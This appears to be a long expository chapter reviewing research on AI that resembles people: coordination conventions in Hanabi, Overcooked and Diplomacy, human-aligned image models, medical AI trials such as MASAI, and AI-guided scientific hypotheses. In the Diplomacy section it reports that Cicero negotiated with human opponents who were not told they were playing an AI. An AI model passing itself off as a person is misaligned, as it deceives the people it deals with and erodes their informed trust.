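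"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good conventions, provided both players use the same one. A program trained by self-play settles on one of them by accident and scores 10 with its copy. With a partner who uses the other, it loses 10 every time. If the partner shares its convention with probability p, signalling earns on average:

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

For two programs trained separately, p is one half and signalling earns an average of 0. Removing the wall always earns 5, so signalling is better on average only if p is above 0.75. More self-play provides no evidence about p, because a copy always uses the same convention. Knowledge of people can help. If 90% of people took "light on" to mean a cat, a program that used their convention would average 8 with human partners.

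Most cooperative tasks have far more than two possible conventions. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that a program that developed a language by self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English, even with unlimited computing.

People rely heavily on such conventions. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculated how often the cards people played would be expected to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Human pairs failed 26.2 percentage points less often than expected, so they must have inferred more from their partners' choice of hints than the literal content.

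The same study examined games between people and three AI programs. Based on the literal evidence alone, the cards people played had a 38% to 41% chance of failing, whichever program they played with. These plays failed 34.4% of the time with a program that did not consider how the person might act on its hints, and as little as 14.4% of the time with the programs that did. Two participants made more than half of these plays, but the difference also appeared when the researchers compared the same person's games with different programs.

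### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it in a dish for 20 points. The researchers recorded 12 to 17 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained an agent with this network as its partner, and compared it with one agent trained by self-play and another trained with a small population of similar agents.

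Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the imitation scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as its better rival in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant, and in some kitchens it and its human partner outscored two people playing together. But the researchers had excluded some games in which people mostly watched the AI or got in its way. When those games were included, its lead over the self-play agent was just short of significant (p = 0.06).

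The self-play agents had rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and would wait for the person to deliver the soup from it while the person filled the other pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually moved in one direction for a given job, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. These problems hurt performance less with real people than in simulation, perhaps because people learned the agent's habits and worked around them.

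An agent can benefit from predicting people without copying them. When Carroll and colleagues used the imitation as the cook in simulations, it tended to do better than the self-play agents but worse than the agent trained alongside it, which did not play like a person. The chess programs that used Maia to predict a weak partner's moves benefited in the same way.

### Whether human data are necessary

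The imitation may have helped only because it was erratic and exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but suggested training one agent on many kitchens to find out. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) did so through self-play and found that the resulting agents could work with new partners, including people, in kitchens they had never seen.

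Another approach is to vary the partners an agent trains with. Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained an agent with a range of self-play partners, some only half trained (*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, 2021). Zhang, Liang and colleagues varied both partners and kitchens (*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 2026). In two kitchens, 73 people scored more with the resulting agent than with any of five others, and rated it the most adaptable. None of the six agents had trained with a model of people, so the experiment doesn't show whether human data would have helped further.

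In a small game, then, enough variety can apparently cover much of what people do. But agents trained to score highly will leave out things that people do for other reasons. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra moves, so agents trained for points make only onion soup. An agent trained with them spoils the plans of a person who dislikes onions and wants to cook with tomatoes.

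### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is much larger. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all move at once. A player's unit can support another player's attack, so allies matter even though only one player can win outright. DORA, a program trained by self-play, was superhuman at a two-player version but did poorly in the full game with human-like players.

Bakhtin and colleagues, then mostly at Meta, dealt with this by human-regularised training, which rewards winning and penalises straying from human play. Each player in the program's calculations tries to maximise:

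U = u − λ·D(π‖τ)

Here u is the player's expected result, π is the list of probabilities with which it chooses each move, and τ is the corresponding list from a network trained to imitate people. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from τ. It is the average of log(π/τ) over the moves the player makes. The number λ sets the price of departing. If Q(a) is the expected result of move a, the best compromise is to choose each move with a probability proportional to:

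τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ)

When two moves are equally good, the second factor is the same for both, so the player chooses between them in the same proportions as people do, as the cat-and-dog game required. When one move is better, the choice depends on λ. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B is worth 0.1 more. The player chooses B 11% of the time when λ is 1, 23% when λ is 0.1, and almost 100% when λ is 0.01. AlphaGo estimated that people would make its move 37 once in 10,000 games. With λ at 0.01, a player would choose even a move that rare about 69% of the time if it had the same advantage of 0.1, so a mild penalty need not rule out superhuman moves.

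The resulting program, Diplodocus, used a range of values of λ to predict the other players' moves but a very low value to choose most of its own. It predicted that others would play more or less like people, and it usually played close to the best reply. Earlier programs that started by imitating people and then trained by self-play without a penalty drifted away from human play.

In a 200-game tournament without messages, each game had one program and six people, so an average player would score one seventh, or about 14%. The two versions of Diplodocus had trained with different penalties.

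| Player | Games | Average score (± standard error) | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 13 | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| Program trained to beat an imitation of people | 50 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA, self-play only | 50 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins of error are too wide to conclude that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or than the program in the fourth row, which also used human data. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to attribute to chance. Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which program was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and each said they would most like to cooperate with one of its two versions.

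Diplomacy players normally negotiate in private before each move. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, built Cicero to negotiate too. Cicero used the same kind of penalty to predict each player's move from the board and the conversation so far. It then chose a move for itself and one to seek from its partner. A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games wrote a message to fit that plan. Filters removed many of the messages that were nonsensical or revealed too much.

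Cicero played 40 games in an online league and had an average score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Its opponents had not been told that they were playing an AI, and only one said they suspected it, in a chat after a game. Cicero sometimes contradicted its own plans, but people also do that when they have only five minutes to negotiate. The result shows that people will cooperate with an AI they take for a person. They might trust it less, or exploit it more, if they knew it was an AI.

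### Language models as partners

Language models learn from human writing, so they may pick up many human conventions without special training. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tested more than 20 models on games in which players must make the same choice without communicating. The models often did as well as people or better, but failed when the obvious choice depended on common sense about numbers or on cultural nuance.

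Hayler and colleagues found worse results in the cat-and-dog game. Google's Gemini 3 Pro treated "light on" as naturally meaning a cat, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 treated it as meaning a dog. Two much smaller models usually made the right choice, which was to remove the wall. GPT-5.2 at first removed it about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when the researchers told it that its partner was a copy of itself. It then turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light.

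Later in 2026, newer models did well at a different version of the problem. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write a program to play with unknown partners. The models had up to two hours to test the program against copies of itself and revise it. In a harder version of Overcooked, programs written in separate runs worked well together, even when different companies' models had written them. The researchers also tried Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25.

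| Program | With its copy | With bots trained on people's games | With a bot that follows a player community's conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.5 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Off-belief learning, a method designed for unfamiliar partners | 24.1 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Written by Claude Fable 5.1, given the community's conventions | 21.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
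| Self-play with a penalty for departing from a program by GPT-6 Astra | 24.3 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

The method in the last row resembles the Diplomacy method, but a program replaced the imitation of people. GPT-6 Astra wrote the program from a description of the conventions. This could be useful for tasks where people can explain their conventions but have left few records of following them. A comparison of the two Claude rows shows that learning one community's conventions greatly improved play with a bot that followed them but slightly worsened play with the bots trained on people's games, so a designer has to ask which people the AI should resemble.

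None of these Hanabi partners was a live person, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the scores as evidence of safe or effective cooperation with people. Overcooked provides some direct evidence. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) used a language model to produce explicit decision rules for an agent. When the agent played with real people in five kitchens, its average score was higher if its rules included a prediction of what the person would do next. For instance, if it predicted that the person would deliver a finished soup, it could start on the onions for the next one.

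### Seeing things as people do

Resemblance can also help an AI that works alone. Image models often group pictures by appearance. One placed lizards near plants and fruit that had similar textures, colours or backgrounds, while people would put lizards with other animals. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in 2025, tried to correct this in three steps:

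1. They took a collection of human answers to an odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and pick the one that doesn't belong. They adjusted a large image model, the "teacher", to reproduce these answers, including how uncertain people were. It matched 61.7% of the answers in a test, and people's own disagreements limit any model to about 67%.
2. They used the teacher to sort a large photo collection into broad groups, then drew sets of three with two pictures from one group and one from another. The teacher judged these too, which gave the researchers far more examples than they could have collected from people.
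3. They trained other image models to match the teacher's judgements, with a penalty for changing the models' weights too much, so that they would keep what they already knew.

On pictures from broadly different categories, the models originally agreed with the majority of people 36% to 57% of the time. Afterwards they agreed 66% to 69% of the time, more often than one person typically agrees with the rest (62%).

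The models also became more useful. When they had to learn categories from a single labelled picture of each, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. It rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to get wrong and people tend to get right. That test favours models that have become more like people, but the models also improved on tests that weren't chosen for being easy for people, such as recognising kinds of dog that were missing from their training pictures.

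### What else comes with resemblance

A model that learns from people's judgements can also learn their mistakes, as a program trained on the radiologists' grades would have done in the knee study. Muttenthaler and colleagues call human judgement "full of flaws" and say that perfect agreement with it may not always be desirable. Grouping lizards with animals is correct, so copying people did no harm there. A model that only imitates people has no other source of information to correct their mistakes. The Diplomacy programs had some protection, because they could calculate that an unusual move was better and make it despite the penalty.

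*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) suggests on theoretical grounds that low similarity to people, as well as high similarity, can help a model learn from a few examples. As a loose analogy, a film critic whose taste is the exact opposite of a reader's is as good a guide as one who shares it, and one who agrees about half the time is the least useful. But the reader has to know that the critic's taste is opposite, and someone working with a very unfamiliar kind of AI may not have had time to learn how it differs from people.

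## Medical diagnosis: assisting doctors or outperforming them

A hospital can use AI to read a scan without a doctor, to advise the doctor who reads it, or to decide how many doctors should read it. The strongest evidence that AI improves diagnosis comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening, in which AI both advised doctors and decided how many should read each scan. Trials in which AI only advised doctors have had weaker results, even when the AI was more accurate than the doctors.

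### Breast screening in Sweden

Swedish screening centres normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, because a second reader catches some cancers that the first misses. This takes a lot of time from scarce specialists, who find cancer in only about 5 women in 1,000. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could direct their attention better. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI.

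*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial in which a computer assigned each woman to a group after her scan, so neither she nor the person taking the image knew which group she was in. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of scans at each score.

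- Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist.
- Scans scoring 10 went to two.
- On scans scoring 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists saw only after reading the scan without them.
- For the riskiest 1% of scans, radiologists had instructions to call the woman back for more tests unless the program was obviously wrong.

Like REDMOD, Transpara had learned from confirmed cancers, including some that were visible on earlier scans but that radiologists had missed.

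Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, counted the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed the women for two years to find interval cancers, those detected between screenings. The interval cancer counts are from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

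| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did less work because most scans had one reader instead of two. If one scan in ten gets a second reader, radiologists make 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer. The actual reduction was 44%, counting the meetings where they discussed doubtful scans. Skipping the other second readings was fairly safe because, in earlier studies of the same program, 87% to 90% of the cancers found by screening were in scans scoring 10.

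The researchers tested the scores, the marks and the instruction about the riskiest 1% as a package, so any of them could be responsible for the extra cancers detected. They also had no group in which the AI read alone, so the trial shows a gain over radiologists alone but can't show whether radiologists with AI do better than AI alone. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI alone beat radiologists in laboratory studies but only matched them on the records of real screening programmes.

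The number of interval cancers is a better test of screening than the number of cancers it finds, because interval cancers tend to be aggressive and are the ones screening is meant to catch early. The drop from 93 to 82 could easily be chance, but the trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer afterwards. Because people were assigned at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Some of the 65 extra cancers are probably ones that the next screening would have caught. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm, and these would also inflate the last row of the table. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

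Hospitals can also use AI as a third reader. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, radiologists discussed the scan at a meeting, even if both readers had cleared it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. This arrangement keeps the radiologists' judgement independent of the AI's, but it doesn't save the second reader's time.

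### Why accurate predictions did not help radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested AI purely as an adviser. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had been trained on about 224,000 X-rays and was not given the histories.

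The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, whereas seeing the patient's history cut their average error by 4%. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, moving their estimates about 18% closer to them. Confident predictions that a disease was absent made radiologists more accurate, while uncertain predictions made them less accurate. Seeing the predictions also helped when radiologists were unsure themselves, but made them less accurate when they were already confident that a patient didn't have the disease.

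Agarwal and colleagues explain this by two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they counted what both they and the AI had seen in the X-ray twice, as in the model by Amin and colleagues. A simplified version of the equation that Agarwal and colleagues fitted to the radiologists' estimates is:

log(new odds) = d · log(own odds) + b · log(L)

Here "own odds" are the odds the radiologist gives that the patient has the disease before seeing the AI's prediction. L is the factor by which the prediction should change those odds. An ideal radiologist would have b and d equal to 1, and would calculate L from only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. In the experiment, d was close to 1 but b was smaller, and the radiologists behaved as if L didn't depend on what they had already seen.

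Suppose 20% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%. The AI's prediction is also 40%, based only on the same shadow, so the right answer is still 40%. But on its own, that prediction would multiply the odds for an average patient by 2.67. A radiologist who applies that factor to an estimate of 40% ends up at 64%. One who gives the AI half weight, with b at 0.5, still ends up at 52%, and may now recommend treatment. Giving the AI too little weight would do no harm by itself, because the radiologist would still move in the right direction, just not far enough.

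A perfect combination of the radiologists' judgement and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. But the radiologists couldn't combine the two that well, so Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction.

This experiment measured accuracy as agreement with the average view of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. An AI that noticed something all five had missed would therefore have received a lower accuracy score. In MASAI, by contrast, biopsies confirmed the cancers.

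The radiologists in MASAI also saw the AI's scores and could have made the same mistakes. But their hospital had decided in advance how to respond to certain scores, such as by adding a second reader or calling the woman back by default, so it relied less on each radiologist to weigh the scores correctly. This may be why MASAI succeeded, although the two studies also used different programs for different diseases.

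### Diagnosis from written cases

Language models can diagnose from a description of the patient, a task with far more possible answers than reading a mammogram. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) describes an experiment in late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Graders gave points for the final diagnosis, but also for plausible alternatives, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps.

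The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave it, while the doctors had no training in how to use it. A model can also easily fill in every part of a form, while a doctor with an hour for six cases may leave some blank. So GPT-4's 16-point lead over the doctors who used it doesn't translate directly into a lead in diagnosing patients. In a related trial with 92 doctors, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, GPT-4 did raise doctors' scores on questions about treatment.

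In cases like these, the doctor starts with all the relevant facts. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tests whether Microsoft's system MAI-DxO can also work out what to ask. It turns 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into puzzles that begin with two or three sentences about a patient. The player can ask questions and order tests, each with a price, before making a diagnosis. Another language model, which has the full record, supplies the answers. It makes up plausible results for tests that aren't in the record, so that a missing result doesn't reveal that the player is on the wrong track.

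MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a list of the most likely diseases, the second picks tests, the third argues against the leading theory, the fourth watches costs and the fifth checks for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model named an antibiotic as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser first and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

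| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| o3 without the panel | 79% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper version | 80% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors were all generalists, although a generalist would normally refer these cases to a specialist. They couldn't use search engines, other online references or AI, partly because the published answers are online. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each case, and the best of them got 41% right. Nori and colleagues call the system's performance superhuman, but to show that it beats the best people, they would have to test it against specialists with their usual resources or against a hospital team. They themselves ask which comparison is fair.

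Every patient in the puzzles also had something wrong with them. A system that always looks for a rare disease does well on such cases, but in an ordinary clinic it could send healthy people for expensive and risky tests. The study couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would do that.

### Trials with real patients

A review cited by *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) found 4,609 studies of language models in medicine up to September 2025. Only 19 were prospective randomised trials involving patients or doctors.

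One of the largest trials since then took place in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. The clinic company Penda Health gave its officers AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes in the background and warn them of possible mistakes. An earlier study of 39,849 visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025). One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that without it she would have sent home a child whose condition a specialist later confirmed.

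In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Experts who read a sample of the notes were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate slightly favored AI, with a range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, and there was little room for one because only about 2% of treatments failed in either group.

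A study in Nigeria suggests why notes might improve more than patients' health does. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had 21 health workers at two clinics examine patients, write a care plan and revise it after reading a language model's comments. A doctor then examined and treated the same patients, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

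The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. University doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The advice also led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have come back negative, but to add tests for urinary infection and anaemia that came back negative.

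The model could comment only on what the health worker had written down, so it could make the note from an incomplete examination more convincing. Its advice improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms the doctor had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctor's. The health workers followed about a third of its recommendations and were barely better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

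These results weaken all evidence that rests on reading notes, including the earlier Kenyan study and the better diagnoses in the Kenyan trial. They also show that written cases leave out the work of noticing the right facts first. The models in both countries are old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer one would probably give better advice, but it would still depend on the examination and on the person deciding what to do with its advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors judged skin conditions more accurately with a model's help, but they also relied on it when its answers were wrong.

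### Mixed groups of doctors and models

A computer can combine the separate answers of doctors and AI, so neither has to persuade the other. Researchers led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development simulated this using more than 40,000 diagnoses that medical professionals and five AI models made for over 2,100 written cases. The institute's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of AI models did better than 85% of the individual professionals. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only models. Adding even one model to a group of people helped, and so did adding one person to a group of models.

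The researchers' explanation is that people and models make different mistakes, so when the models failed, people often knew the answer. The effect was greatest for questions with many possible answers. To see why that could be, suppose three judges each have an even chance of being right, independently of one another. On a yes-or-no question, their majority vote is also right half the time. But if there are hundreds of possible diagnoses, two judges who are wrong will seldom name the same one, so any two who agree are probably right. If we accept the diagnosis that at least two judges share, and pick one of the three at random when they all differ, we will be right about 62.5% of the time.

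The models in the study came from around the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, and stronger models make fewer errors for doctors to correct. If a model gets 30 cases in 100 wrong and doctors would have solved half of those, combining their answers perfectly would add 15 correct diagnoses. If a newer model gets only 6 wrong and doctors would again have solved half, it would add 3. A simple vote could even be less accurate than the newer model alone, because doctors would outvote it on cases it had right. So the benefit of adding doctors has probably shrunk, and their votes should now count for less.

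It may not have disappeared, though. The Go program KataGo beat every professional and still made mistakes that amateurs could see, and a strong medical model could have similar weaknesses. Finding out would require a new test of mixed groups. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, against eight doctors on 150 simulated consultations, but the doctors and models worked separately.

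### Findings that doctors cannot see

In 2018 researchers at Google reported that a program could identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, although eye specialists knew of no visible difference that would let them do so. The prediction has little practical use, but it showed that medical images contain information that experts don't see.

Researchers can easily check a program's prediction of a patient's sex against the records, but finding out how the program made it from a photograph is much harder. If one clinic saw more men and used a different camera, the program could score well by detecting which camera was used. If it also scores well on photographs from other hospitals, a shortcut of that kind is less likely, but researchers still don't know which features the program uses.

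Forecasts of future disease are harder to check. The information service DenseBreast-info describes programs that estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to ten years, using patterns in a mammogram that human readers can't see. As with REDMOD, a second look at the scan may not show whether the program is right, and a woman who stays healthy doesn't prove a high-risk forecast wrong. American guidelines allow doctors to consider an extra MRI scan for women whose five-year risk is at least 1.7%. Of 1,000 women exactly at that threshold, about 983 would not develop breast cancer within five years. Researchers can test the forecasts only on large groups of women, over years.

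Doctors can sometimes check an AI's assessment sooner by using a different kind of test. In the randomised trial described in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, a hospital in Stockholm used AI to select women for an MRI after their mammogram. An MRI can show a tumour that a mammogram doesn't, so doctors can check the AI's assessment without waiting for the cancer to grow, although this works only for cancers that are already present.

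Without such a check, a program can fail unnoticed. Sánchez cites one that hospitals were using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it independently, it scored 0.63 on a scale where guessing would score 0.5. Routine use had not exposed this weakness. A doctor sees one warning at a time and can't tell how often the program is wrong.

### Whether doctors lose their skill

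During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can watch the video and point them out. In a randomised trial cited by Sánchez, with 685 patients, doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the rate rose from 20.3% to 29.1% with AI. Most of the extra adenomas in the first trial were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed cancer.

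A 2025 Polish study examined how well doctors who had grown used to AI performed colonoscopies without it. Before their hospitals introduced AI, the doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found them in 22.4%.

The study was observational and compared different patients at different times. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, perhaps because doctors now used AI for those most likely to have them. The doctors may also have been busier, or may have kept their skills but taken less care over colonoscopies without AI. Sánchez therefore treats the finding as a signal that needs testing. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them work without it.

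Even if the whole drop was due to AI, patients could still be better off overall. Suppose AI raises detection by 9 to 14 percentage points when doctors use it, as in the trials, and loss of skill lowers detection by 6 points when they don't. A hospital would then find more adenomas in total if it used AI in more than about 30% to 40% of colonoscopies. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different hospitals and a less skilled doctor may also do worse with AI. The patients harmed would be those whose doctor has no AI, because the system has failed or the clinic can't afford it.

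MASAI can't show whether radiologists lose skill in the same way. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so they read without AI in roughly half their sessions. At a hospital that adopts the system for everyone, radiologists would no longer get that practice reading without AI. Keeping some sessions without AI might be worthwhile, both to maintain the skill and to measure whether it is declining.

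### Who is responsible for the diagnosis

Most medical AI leaves the final decision to a doctor. Agarwal and colleagues note that the tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration typically support doctors rather than act alone. One advantage is that the patient knows who is accountable. Responsibility for an AI system, by contrast, is spread across the developer, the hospital and the user, according to Sánchez.

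But doctors can protect patients from the AI's mistakes only if they recognise them, and the trials give little reason to expect that they will. In Kenya, experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and judged its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Clinical officers followed the advice completely in 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The experts thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were justified in only 28% of cases. Doctors also follow AI advice that is wrong. Sánchez cites experiments in which wrong suggestions from AI sharply reduced the accuracy of doctors reading scans, and misled even doctors who had been trained in how AI works.

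Suppose a doctor and a more accurate AI disagree about 100 patients, and the AI is right in 70 cases and the doctor in the other 30. If doctors are blamed for wrongly overruling the AI but not for wrongly following it, the safest choice for them is always to follow it, and 30 patients get the wrong diagnosis. If the blame is reversed, the safest choice is always to overrule it, and 70 patients get the wrong diagnosis. Neither rule rewards doctors for working out which cases the AI has got right.

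It would be fairer to hold doctors responsible for what they can know. They can examine the patient properly, give the AI accurate information and overrule it when they have relevant facts that it lacks, such as a symptom that isn't in the notes. They can't tell from one patient that a program has become unreliable. The hospital can detect this from the results of thousands of patients, so it should answer for choosing the program and continuing to check it. The developer should answer for the accuracy it claimed.

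In the MASAI procedure, for example, only one radiologist reads a woman's scan if it scores 3, because the hospital adopted that rule. If that radiologist misses a tumour that a second one would have seen, the radiologist may have made a mistake, but the hospital is responsible for not having a second reader. The hospital can defend the rule with the trial's results, even though the rule will be worse for some women.

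The case for moving responsibility away from the doctor is strongest where no specialist looks at the image. Sánchez describes a program that screens people with diabetes for eye disease on its own. In a trial with 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't. A family doctor who uses it can make sure patients who test positive see a specialist. But that doctor usually can't read a retinal photograph well enough to find the roughly one in eight cases the program misses.

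## Scientific hypotheses that researchers would not have tried

Scientists have to decide which questions are worth asking. Drugs, diseases and chemical compounds can be combined in far more ways than anyone can test, so researchers mostly try the combinations that occur to them, which depend on what they have studied and whom they know. AI can predict which combinations they will try next, or look for promising ones they will probably miss.

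Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, do both with much the same data. They built a network from published papers. Its points are authors, materials (chemical compounds or drugs) and properties, such as being able to treat a certain disease. Each paper links all the points that appear in it. They ignored the text apart from the names of materials and properties.

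### One walk through the network

A random walk over this network imitates the way an idea might reach a scientist. Ferroelectric materials, which are useful in sensors, have an electric polarisation that can be reversed. Sodium nitrite is one of them. A walk from the property to the material might go like this, with two invented scientists:

1. Start at ferroelectricity and pick a random paper that mentions it.
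2. Pick one of the paper's authors, Ana.
3. Pick another of Ana's papers, and from it her co-author, Ben.
4. Pick another of Ben's papers, which is about sodium nitrite, and from it pick sodium nitrite.

In real life, Ben might mention sodium nitrite to Ana, who would wonder whether it was ferroelectric. If many walks from ferroelectricity reach sodium nitrite, many scientists could have that thought. Walks rarely cross between fields that share no scientists.

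Sourati and Evans ran 250,000 walks for each property, using only papers from the previous five years. They deleted the authors from each walk and treated the remaining list of materials and properties as a sentence. From these sentences, a standard language program learned which names tend to occur near each other. Sourati and Evans took the 50 materials closest to the property as their predictions.

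### Predicting what scientists will do

The results were compared with those of a text-only model trained on the words in papers' abstracts. Precision is the share of the 50 predictions that came true.

| | Candidates | What counted as success | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy materials, predicted from 2001 | About 100,000 compounds | A paper mentioned the material with the property for the first time, by the end of 2018 | About 100% higher than text-only |
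| New uses for drugs, predicted from 2001 | About 4,000 approved drugs, for 100 diseases | Experts who maintain a database recorded a link between the drug and the disease | 43% higher than text-only |
| COVID-19, predicted from the start of 2020 | About 4,000 approved drugs | The drug entered a registered COVID-19 study within 12 months, whatever the result | 36% to 38%, compared with 10% for text-only |

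Sourati and Evans describe the COVID-19 result as 350% to 400% higher, but 38% is 3.8 times 10%, or 280% higher. The abstract of an earlier version, *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (2021), gives 260%. The result is still impressive. Only about 7% of the candidate drugs had entered a COVID-19 study by August 2021, so the text-only model, at 10%, did little better than picking at random.

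One successful prediction was progesterone, a sex hormone. Before 2020 hardly any papers connected it with coronaviruses, but walks often reached it through papers on virology, immunology, sex differences in disease, and the female reproductive system. The researchers who began a trial of progesterone reasoned similarly, noting that fewer women than men were dying of COVID-19 and that the hormone reduces inflammation.

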